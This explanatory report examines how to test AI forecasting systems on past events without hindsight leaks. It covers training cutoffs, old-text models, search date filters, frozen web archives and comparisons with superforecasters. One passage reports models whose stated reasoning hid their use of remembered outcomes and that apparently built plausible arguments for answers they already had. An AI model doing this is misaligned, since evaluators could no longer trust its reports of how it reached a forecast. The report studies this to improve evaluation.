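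A model may also have learned facts in training that it doesn't give when asked. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for its August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's question) stating that its cutoff was November 2023. The model then gave the correct date of 15 November, which wasn't public until 8 November, after OpenAI's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues don't count this as proof, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

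System prompts can also contain facts newer than the model's training data. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the training data ended in November 2024. A tester using the app would have unintentionally given the model that fact.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. FutureSearch needed cutoff dates for three models whose developers publish none, so it asked the models about events from known months and told them to answer UNKNOWN rather than guess. It took the last month whose events a model still answered correctly about as that model's cutoff. When asked directly for their cutoffs, two of the models had given dates months away from the measured ones, and the third never answered.

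The safe limit is the model's release date, since nobody can train a released model on later events without changing it. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months after the stated training cutoff. Either choice leaves testers with even fewer questions. The two dates may be much the same, now that companies release models so soon after the cutoff.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

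If an instruction could make a model disregard later events, testers could use any settled question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had settled before the models' earliest training cutoff, so all nine models had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 were meant to have settled after the latest cutoff. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

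Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the known outcomes and 0.24 on the unknown ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap and left about 0.07, several times larger than most differences between leading models on retrodiction benchmarks. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for a model to ignore.

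The researchers also asked the models to reason in steps before answering, to help them follow the rule, but this made little difference to the scores. Another language model checked the reasoning for references to anything after January 2023 and found none in more than 98% of cases. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 94% of a small sample. The forecasts still benefited from knowledge of the outcomes, even though the reasoning rarely showed it.

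When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting point of 10–20%. It then forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A careful person might also have gone from 15% to 4%, so this answer alone isn't enough to identify a leak. Other leaks were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. It said 100% and cited the parliaments that had ratified the accession.

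The three models trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning had the cleanest traces but a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues think this training taught models to write a respectable argument for an answer they already had. They didn't test that explanation, and a simpler one is that these models retain more of their training data.

### Were the later questions harder?

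The gap would mean little if the later questions were just harder to forecast. Li and colleagues checked this with questions that settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered those months, while GPT-5.1's stated cutoff was September. On the same questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204.

DeepSeek isn't a better forecaster in general, since it scored worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 to 0.21) on questions that neither model had seen. Its lead of 0.068 on the late-2024 questions therefore probably understates how much it gained from its training data. Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for this comparison, so luck may account for part of the lead.

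Each model's scores also got worse around its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. If the questions had become harder at some point, both models should have got worse at the same time.

Human forecasts also suggest that the later questions were not much harder. The Metaculus community's predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. The 0.011 difference is much smaller than the 0.07 that remained for the models. But always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so these early forecasts contained little information, and their scores might not show a real difference in difficulty.

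Li and colleagues also made mistakes in sorting outcomes into known and unknown. They list a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 2025 as an unknown outcome for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their table puts that model's cutoff in January 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini cited a report from 25 November 2024. Errors like this put known outcomes in the unknown group, which makes the measured gap smaller, so the conclusion that instructions don't reliably remove knowledge of outcomes still seems to hold.

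### Testing with events nobody could predict

A good forecast of an old event could come from skill or from memory. Sarkar and Vafa separate the two by looking for successes that skill can't explain. They write an outcome as

outcome = best possible forecast from what was known + surprise.

The surprise in an outcome is the part that nothing known at the time could predict. If a model's forecasts are correlated with the surprise, the model must have used later information, which Sarkar and Vafa call lookahead bias. This bias is easiest to see in events that were almost entirely a surprise.

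Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 corporate earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The calls took place from September to November 2019. They asked the model for each company's risks in 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. "COVID-19", a term that didn't exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2%.

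Searching for forbidden words catches only the most obvious leaks, so the researchers ran the same test on calls from late 2018 and asked about risks in 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% of the answers about 2020. A reader who saw only one answer warning of a disease outbreak might have credited the model with foresight.

Their other test used elections for the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Economists often treat very close races as unpredictable. Llama 2 received short biographies of the two leading candidates and was asked to name the more likely winner using only information from before election day. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, it was right 70–80% of the time. This shows a leak from training only if the biographies contain no hint of the result, and biographies downloaded years later may contain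 one.

Researchers sometimes try to keep a model from recalling outcomes by hiding names and dates. In one experiment, GPT-4 still identified 70% of companies from excerpts of their earnings calls with the company name removed, and 61% when product names were also removed. Hiding more would also remove information that a forecaster could use without remembering the outcome.

If a model predicts something unpredictable, these tests show that it has seen later information. They can't rule this out for a model that doesn't, because it may have seen later information that the test didn't reveal.

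### How FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5

FutureSearch faced this problem when it added Claude Opus 5 to BTF-3. The benchmark's questions are set in late April or May 2026, and Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so the model could have seen some outcomes. FutureSearch sells forecasts, and its leading system partly relies on Opus 5, so it had a commercial reason to hope the checks would find nothing.

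FutureSearch began with recall probes, multiple-choice questions about events from May 2026 that would have been hard to guess, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. Opus 5 got none of the five right and also missed the winner of the Masters golf tournament in April. FutureSearch concluded that the knowledge Opus 5 can recall fades around March. But with only five questions, a model that knew a third of such answers would still miss all five about 13% of the time, ignoring lucky guesses. The result also shows a weakness in measuring cutoffs by recall, which would have dated Opus 5's knowledge about two months too early.

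FutureSearch then compared Opus 5's lead over other models across different dates. If Opus 5 had learned outcomes in training, its lead should have been largest on questions that settled just before or soon after its training data ended. Instead, its lead was smaller on questions that settled within days of late May than on those that settled six weeks later. Its lead also stayed level or grew slightly for questions set at later dates. This check is the most persuasive because it can detect a leak that affects the forecasts without appearing in the reasoning.

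A model that learned the outcomes in training might also give near-certain forecasts unusually often. Opus 5 gave fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most other models. FutureSearch also found no question on which Opus 5 was nearly certain and correct while every other model disagreed. These results make widespread recall of exact outcomes unlikely. They would not reveal a vague memory that moved a forecast from 40% to 60%, which could still improve the score.

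Finally, FutureSearch read the reasoning behind Opus 5's largest wins. Every important source was from before the question's date, and the other models had access to the same sources. Most of the wins were on questions with deadlines, where Opus 5 correctly doubted that the event would happen in time. FutureSearch takes this as a sign of good research. But Li and colleagues found leaks behind equally clean reasoning, so this check adds little to the others.

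FutureSearch says it can't rule out a subtler advantage. Opus 5's training data cover more of the news of early 2026 than those of a model whose data end in 2025, which may help it search for the right things even if the data include none of the outcomes. Some of its 0.011 lead over Claude Opus 4.8, whose data end in January 2026, could come from this. But GPT-6 Astra, whose data run to April, scored no better than Opus 4.8, so other factors clearly matter too. A newly released model would have the same advantage in real use, but would lose it as its data went out of date.

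The published checks cover only Opus 5, although Astra's training data also end close to the questions' dates. FutureSearch has released the questions, so outsiders could repeat the checks on any model they can run.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid most of these doubts by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Two teams did this to study financial forecasting. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

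Other teams have built models with much earlier cutoffs. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't forget the war that followed. Their Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, the largest of these models, which they trained on English text from before 1931.

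The table gives each model's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of text in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Each year, 1999–2024 | About 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | Each year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
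| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

### Stock forecasts without hindsight

He and colleagues first checked whether their models had learned about events after their training cutoffs. They had each model complete sentences about six major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models got 76 of 80 completions right for events before their cutoffs and none of 76 for later ones. For a sentence about 2020 that should have ended with COVID-19, many of the earlier models gave "Asian flu". This is good evidence against an obvious leak, but it doesn't measure forecasting skill, since nobody in 2010 could have named COVID-19.

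Researchers had language models classify company news headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 as good or bad for the share price. For each year, they used a model trained only on earlier text. They calculated the return from buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns vary, was 0.95 for these models. Two ordinary models trained on text from the whole period reached 1.53 and 1.76.

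He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability remains without leakage, because 0.95 is 54% of 1.76. The rest could come from hindsight or from the greater ability of the ordinary models, one of which was trained on about 31 times as much text. A third ordinary model, the small Llama 3.2 1B, reached only 0.38 despite having seen later text, so ability clearly matters a lot.

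Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model's size and amount of training text the same. They used 61,290 daily sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when they gave each year's headlines to the model whose training data ended the year before, and 3.65 when they gave all the headlines to the 2024 model.

They also split the 2024 model's ratings into two parts, the older model's rating and the difference between the two models' ratings. That difference helped predict the next day's returns. A typical change in it (one standard deviation) went with an extra return of 0.264 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Hindsight is the likely reason, though the 2024 model was also slightly better on general language tests.

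He and colleagues had judged hindsight to be a small problem because their latest ChronoGPT model wasn't the best at trading in every earlier period. Yan and colleagues also tested the ChronoGPT models and found no significant benefit from hindsight, but they did find a significant benefit in their own models and in a third team's. The ChronoGPT models performed poorly overall in this test, so they may have been too weak to use what they had learned.

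Both experiments concern share prices one day ahead. They show that a backtest can cover a decade or more without the model having seen the outcomes in training, but they don't test how well the models would estimate the chance of a war or a new law.

### Measuring surprise decades after the cutoff

The tests on the older models mostly measure surprise. A researcher gives the model a description of an event and calculates the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text. The result, in bits per byte, is the log score with its sign reversed, averaged over the length of the text. A high value means the model gave those words low probability.

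Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature. It was higher for events after 1930 than for earlier ones, increased especially strongly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines for 1700 to 2025 and found that TypewriterLM's surprise also began to rise around its cutoff. A modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise.

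A real cutoff should produce this pattern, but the pattern reflects both poor foresight and unfamiliar language. A description of the first satellite would score as surprising under a 1930 model partly because of its vocabulary, even if the model gave space travel a high probability. A forecasting test would instead have the model estimate the probability of a specific event.

In one informal example, reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely but included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. It gave no probability and concerned a single event. No project on these older models has published forecasts scored with a Brier or log score. Göttlich and colleagues describe their models as a way to study what people in the past believed and how uncertain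 they were, but report no forecasting results.

### Wrong dates in old documents

Even a model meant to be trained only on old text can learn about later events, because libraries and websites often record dates incorrectly. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but an earlier version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, so its answer on whether the war was likely is hard to interpret.

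Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to journals and other serials. The catalogue often dates a serial by the year it began, so a volume from decades later can be mistaken for a document from before 1913. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from such volumes.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found similar problems while building a collection of Polish texts published up to 1918. Thirteen documents were scans from a lending library of modern editions, and checking recorded dates caught none of them. Searching the text for years after 1918 also caused false alarms. Scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a genuine document from 1908 mentioned a loan running until 1968.

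Developers can reduce these errors by being cautious about dates. DGoettlich, who works on Ranke-4B, explained in a forum exchange that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). Yan and colleagues used the date when a program copied each web page, which can't be earlier than the page itself.

Teaching an old-text model to converse can also leak modern information into it. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers during this stage, and acknowledge that this gave its behaviour some modern features. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from words in an old source document, plus a short list of common function words.

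Few leaks show up when researchers ask these models directly about later events. In the models Luo and colleagues tested, at most 0.1% of answers about later events gave both the correct year and correct details, and at most 0.9% gave correct details, whether or not they gave the correct year. But TypewriterLM's best version could fully recall only 6.2% of the events from before its cutoff. A model that can't recall most of its training data would reveal few leaks even if that data contained many.

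### Long horizons from weak forecasters

These models are most useful because the outcomes of their long-range forecasts are already known. In 2026, a tester can ask talkie about events in 1940, 1960 and 1980 and measure how its accuracy declines over a fifty-year horizon.

But the earlier the cutoff, the less text there is to learn from. Talkie had more text than the other models in the table, and it still performed worse than an otherwise identical model that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of that gap. Poor scans are probably part of the reason. In controlled experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern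 facts into the text.

A model's results also depend on how it is tested. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but much worse than commercial models when they had to write the answers. Evaluators might therefore learn more from an old-text model's forecasts by reading its probabilities directly than by asking it to explain a forecast.

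Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement on talkie but still far behind the models people now use for forecasting. If it forecast badly fifty years ahead, a current model might do better. Levine and colleagues also plan to study whether larger models can forecast well further ahead, which could be tested by training models of several sizes on the same old text.

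Questions written today for a model trained only on text up to 1930 would also be biased by hindsight. They could easily cover nuclear weapons and leave out the many things that people in 1930 expected but that never happened. Taking questions from predictions and debates published at the time would reduce this bias. But the answers to a large share of the questions about the 1940s would still depend on the Second World War, so even thousands of them would provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent questions.

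## When search returns the answer

A model's search results may contain outcomes that its training data do not, because the outcomes are usually online by the time anyone runs a retrodiction test. Testers often set the search engine's date filter to the day of the forecast and trust it to return only older material.

### What date filters let through

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 settled questions from Metaculus tournaments. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages from Google with the filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page for later information, from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (reveals the answer).

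Google searches returned at least one page with a major clue from after the cutoff for about 71% of questions, and a page that revealed the answer for about 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were about 81% and 55%. People who graded a sample of 134 pages agreed with the model's grades 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by a single grade.

In an earlier preprint by El Lahib and colleagues, only 457 of the 38,879 Google pages, about 1.2%, revealed an answer. A tester who spot-checked a few search results could easily miss the problem, but a bot that reads a hundred pages per question has a hundred chances to find an answer.

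Leaks are more common in search results for older questions. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions opened in 2021 contained something from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because site owners had more time to change the older pages. This is a problem for testing long-range forecasts on old questions.

To measure how leaks affect a score, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.244 with no pages, both barely better than always forecasting 50%. With only the pages that held a major clue or the answer, it scored 0.108.

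Those 93 questions aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for having at least one page that gave the answer. If a bot gained the same 0.134 on 41% of a full question set and nothing on the rest, its average score would improve by about 0.055. That is a rough estimate, but it is larger than the 0.033 gap between first and last place on FutureSearch's current retrodiction leaderboard.

### Four ways past the filter

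The most obvious explanation is that pages change. A search engine may file a page under the date it first appeared and still return the current version. One question in the audit was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021. Google's filter let through a missile database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches until 2023. Some pages update automatically. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search service for Tapestry's share price as of July 2024. The service returned the price from July 2025, which it had picked up from a live widget.

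Boxes of related stories can also reveal the answer. For the same missile question, Google returned an article from 2016 with nothing recent in its main text. But the page linked to a story about a launch in December 2023, which settled the question.

Some pages carry wrong dates, so a second check on the date doesn't help. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. In a similar case reported in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), an agent forecasting as of 30 January 2026 used the search engine Brave to look for the favourites in the women's Olympic downhill. Brave returned a fan-written page dated 9 January that named all three medallists from the race in February.

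A leak is hardest to catch when a page reveals the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. It listed no war in the relevant years, so a model could infer that the answer was No. El Lahib and colleagues never graded such an absence above 3, so the 41% excludes these cases.

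### What leaks do to claims of human-level skill

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a technical report by Long Phan and colleagues titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. On 12 September, four people who later worked on FutureSearch's first frozen archive published a rebuttal, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. El Lahib and colleagues list the Center's report among studies that relied on date-filtered search or on pages' stated publication dates. They didn't rerun its system, so their audit doesn't show how much of the result came from leaks. But because the safeguard was so weak, the claim of superhuman forecasting needed much stronger evidence.

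Alur and colleagues, at a lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, made a more modest claim a year later and tested it more carefully. In their system, ten agents search and forecast independently. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to resolve them. Finally, a formula pushes the probability away from 50%. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so the researchers call them statistically indistinguishable.

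Very little leakage could produce such a lead. Before rounding, the lead is 0.0034 per question, or 1.7 over the whole set. A leak that turns a 50% forecast into a correct certainty gains 0.25, so seven such leaks would account for the whole lead.

Alur and colleagues therefore had a language model check the search results for later information, and people reviewed 502 of its verdicts. The model had flagged 65 clean results and missed nine of the 25 real leaks. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked later information. The reviewed sample suggests a slightly higher rate, since nine of the 421 results the model had cleared (2.1%) were leaks, but the sample is too small to establish a difference.

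A low leak rate per search result can still affect many questions. If each of the ten agents got four results for a question, and each result had an independent 1.65% chance of containing a leak, about half the questions would have at least one. But real leaks cluster on certain questions, and many don't help a forecaster.

The researchers' worst-case test is more reassuring. They replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flagged results. In a version of the system without the last two steps, this worsened the score from 0.1159 to 0.1166, a change about one fifth the size of the lead. The test still depends on a checker that missed a third of the leaks, but the missed leaks would have to be unusually helpful to change the conclusion.

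They also ran a live test in August 2025, where search could not return an outcome. On the 64 prediction-market questions that settled within days, the system scored 0.100, the market price scored 0.111, and the system without search scored 0.361. This is good evidence that search helps even when the answer isn't available, but the sample is too small to show that the system beat the market.

There are reasons besides leakage to be cautious about the comparison with superforecasters. Before the final formula corrected its forecasts, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues cite the 2024 rebuttal's point that human forecasts deserve the same correction, and report that their system stays ahead when both get it. The system also saw the market price for the 76 questions that came from prediction markets, which improved its score on them from 0.085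 to 0.075. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, it scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. The evidence suggests that the system is roughly as good as superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions, but doesn't show that it is better.

The same checks also invalidated one model's score. When Alur and colleagues compared base models on the busy-market questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.120 and OpenAI's o3 at 0.124 (lower is better). But 17% of its news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, so the researchers rejected the result. Because leakage can vary so much with the model that writes the queries, one model passing these checks doesn't show that another would.

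### Searching a stored copy of the web

A frozen archive closes all four routes if someone captures its pages early enough. Nobody can edit a stored page or add a new story beside it. The capture date replaces the date on the page, and no timeline can run past it.

FutureSearch has built the longest-running series of tests on this principle. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which had hundreds of questions and tens of thousands of stored pages for each. BTF-2 had 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, which Liptay and colleagues say is enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. BTF-3 now has 2,386 questions, up from the 1,907 in Epoch AI's description. Its numeric questions fell from 392 to 371 over the same period, so FutureSearch has evidently removed some questions as well as adding others, and scores from different dates may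 not be comparable.

FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026) describes RetroSearch, the program agents use to reach the stored pages. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to present-day Google, looks up each result in its own database and other archives, and drops any page without a stored copy. A simple language model then writes new previews from the stored text, because Google's previews might contain later facts. The agent receives the remaining results in Google's usual format, so it needs no special training or tools.

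The current BTF-3 leaderboard combines yes-or-no and numeric questions, and lower scores are better.

| System | Reasoning effort | Combined score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own system | Several runs combined | 0.116 | 0.109–0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 0.120 | 0.113–0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extra high | 0.132 | 0.125–0.139 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 0.135 | 0.129–0.141 |
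| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 0.137 | 0.131–0.144 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Extra high | 0.141 | 0.134–0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extra high | 0.142 | 0.135–0.149 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Not given | 0.149 | 0.142–0.156 |
| GLM-5.3 | Not given | 0.149 | 0.143–0.155 |

GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort and the Claude models at extra high, so this table doesn't show which company's best model forecasts better. FutureSearch also plots accuracy against cost, which is a fairer way to compare models run at such different settings.

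### An archive of Reddit posts

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) replaces web pages with an archive of 18.3 million public Reddit posts and comments from 20 forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. Each has an exact creation time, which the database checks against the cutoff whenever it returns a document. An agent can narrow a search by forum, author or month but cannot loosen the cutoff. For searches, the database also skips every month after the cutoff, so a later post could get through only if both controls failed.

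The test uses 216 Polymarket markets, 106 of which resolved Yes. Ye and colleagues set each cutoff to the day before the market closed, or to the end of the archive if that came first. They gave every market to nine small open models, with and without the archive. Eight of the models had better Brier scores with it. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179.

Retrieval helped most on questions about sports, awards and trading, and hurt most on entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment questions were about whether a certain song would top the US chart that week, and most songs don't. The models usually answered No without the archive, but with it they found fans predicting a hit and counted the enthusiasm as evidence.

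### Replaying the news day by day

Most retrodiction tests collect one forecast per question. In FutureSim, an agent instead moves through a simulated period from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026 with 330 open questions, and chooses when to revise its forecasts. It starts with 7.12 million stored news articles. Each time the agent moves to the next day, the program adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any questions that have settled. A sandbox blocks the open internet and all articles from later dates.

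The questions ask for a name or other short answer, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, instead of a yes or no. An agent can spread its probability over up to five answers. It scores 1 if it is certain of the correct answer, 0 if it makes no forecast and −1 if it is certain of a wrong answer. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, ranked the correct answer first on 25% of questions. The open-weight models had negative scores in their standard scaffolds, so they would have scored higher by making no forecasts.

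That 25% is low partly because Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer confidently using news up to June 2025. They also removed questions that models couldn't answer with full web search in April 2026. This second filter probably removed some errors, but it also favoured events whose outcomes are easy to look up.

The replay can reveal a weakness that single forecasts would miss. GPT-5.5 reached only 18% when it received no new articles during the simulation, so the daily news clearly helped. But it reached 31% when the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due. It had much the same news in the full simulation but didn't use all of it, perhaps because it stuck too closely to its earlier forecasts or had too many questions to track.

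### Do retrodiction rankings match live ones?

A frozen archive can rule out leaked answers and still rank forecasters differently from how they would rank in real use. Wildman and colleagues report that the first Bench to the Future gave results comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were open at the time. This is the most direct reassurance available and the right kind of comparison, but it comes from the benchmark's developer, and similar scores don't guarantee the same ranking.

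The results of FutureSearch's own system partly support the BTF-3 ranking. The system leads BTF-3 and has done well in live contests, including the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where it outscored the third-placed human, and that summer's Market Pulse Challenge, where it outscored the second-placed human. But one strong system can't validate a whole ranking, and the other entrants in the live contests are mostly people and bots that don't appear on the BTF-3 board.

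The AIA results are also inconclusive. The system did worse than the market price in retrodiction and better in the live test, but the live test had only 64 settled questions, from a different period.

A proper check would run the same agents, unchanged, on many old and new questions. Going by the spread in FutureSearch's earlier comparison, 100 live questions would be too few to separate any two neighbours in the table above. A test with 1,000 could separate Claude Opus 5 from Opus 4.8, but not Opus 4.8 from GPT-6 Astra. For now, it is reasonable to trust retrodiction to distinguish the top of the BTF-3 board from the bottom, but not to rank the agents in between.

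Developers could test the archive without waiting for outcomes by running an agent on the same open question twice on the same day, once with live search and once with RetroSearch, and comparing the two probabilities. Any consistent difference would come from the search tool, although this test couldn't detect leaks that develop later.

### Faults that remain in frozen archives

RetroSearch returns old pages in the order Google ranks them today. Suppose five drugs were awaiting approval in May and regulators approved one in July. An August search for drugs under review might list May's articles about the approved drug first, because so many people had since searched for it. The agent would read only text from May, but the order would hint at the answer. The number of results could also be a clue if newer pages about an event had pushed most of the stored ones out of Google's list.

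FutureSearch's developers acknowledge the ranking problem. It probably distorts comparisons between agents less than comparisons with people or markets, because every agent uses the same search tool. An agent that searches more could still benefit more. Hindcast and FutureSim avoid live ranking by searching their own archives. Goel and colleagues also match articles to queries using a language model that finished training in mid-2025, so it can't favour articles that later events made important.

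Hindcast has a more serious fault in its choice of markets. Ye and colleagues wanted events that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model search the archive as of each market's closing date and judge how strongly the posts supported the side that won. They kept only markets with strong support. The test is therefore unlikely to include upsets that Reddit failed to foresee, and some of the benefit they report from searching Reddit comes from this selection. The test would be fairer if they chose markets by how much people discussed them, without looking at who won.

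The archive's filter may also introduce a little hindsight. It excludes posts with a voting score below five or with fewer than three comments, so votes and comments made after the cutoff could affect whether an old post is included.

Any archive is also incomplete. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that frozen collections cut agents off from most of the web. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* measured the effect by comparing forecasts made with a news archive alone to forecasts that also used live web search, with a language model screening the web results for later information. For technology, health and culture, the archive alone improved forecasts by about 1.7 to 3.5 Brier Index points, and adding the web raised the improvement to between 4.0 and 6.3. Those questions often depend on company or regulator pages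 that a news archive may lack. For finance and economics, the web added little. A test based only on news could therefore underrate an agent that is good at finding official documents, which matters for questions about AI releases and regulation.

Screening search results is the main alternative to a frozen archive, but its design can also leak information. In *Agentic Time Machine*, the filter is given the question and its answer, and it once withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination because the forecast turned out to be right. The screening model in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* is given neither. It judged that 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed contained later information and withheld them, even though the searches had already used Google's date filter.

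All eight models scored slightly higher with the screened web than with the archive, by at most 1.5 index points. The difference could come from better coverage or from leaks that the screening missed. When the researchers repeated the screening of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, only 14 of the pages that had passed failed. In the Google audit, about one in 28 pages with later information revealed the answer. At these rates, an agent that saw 100 screened pages per question would find a revealing one on fewer than 2% of questions, compared with 41% in the audit. The figure could be higher, because the same model did both rounds of screening and may have missed the same leaks twice.

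## How language models compare with the best human forecasters

In 2022, Andy Zou and colleagues tested language models on forecasting-tournament questions and found them far less accurate than the human crowd. In 2024, a news-searching system by Danny Halawi and colleagues came close to the crowd's accuracy. That year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the median forecast of twelve models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. Those crowds included many ordinary forecasters, so matching them didn't show how models would do against the best forecasters.

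### The early human lead on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calls ForecastBench the only AI forecasting benchmark that includes superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are the template questions, which FRI calls dataset questions, and the other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because models are very good at looking up data and working out how often something has happened before, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

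The overall score is a plain average of the scores on market questions and dataset questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions from 2024 had settled by August 2026, but according to Dominus, those 57 count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

In the first results, the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they still led in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's error was about a quarter larger.

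### FRI's finding of likely parity

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On 16 July, FRI announced that several systems had probably matched them overall. The best system, from Cassi, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

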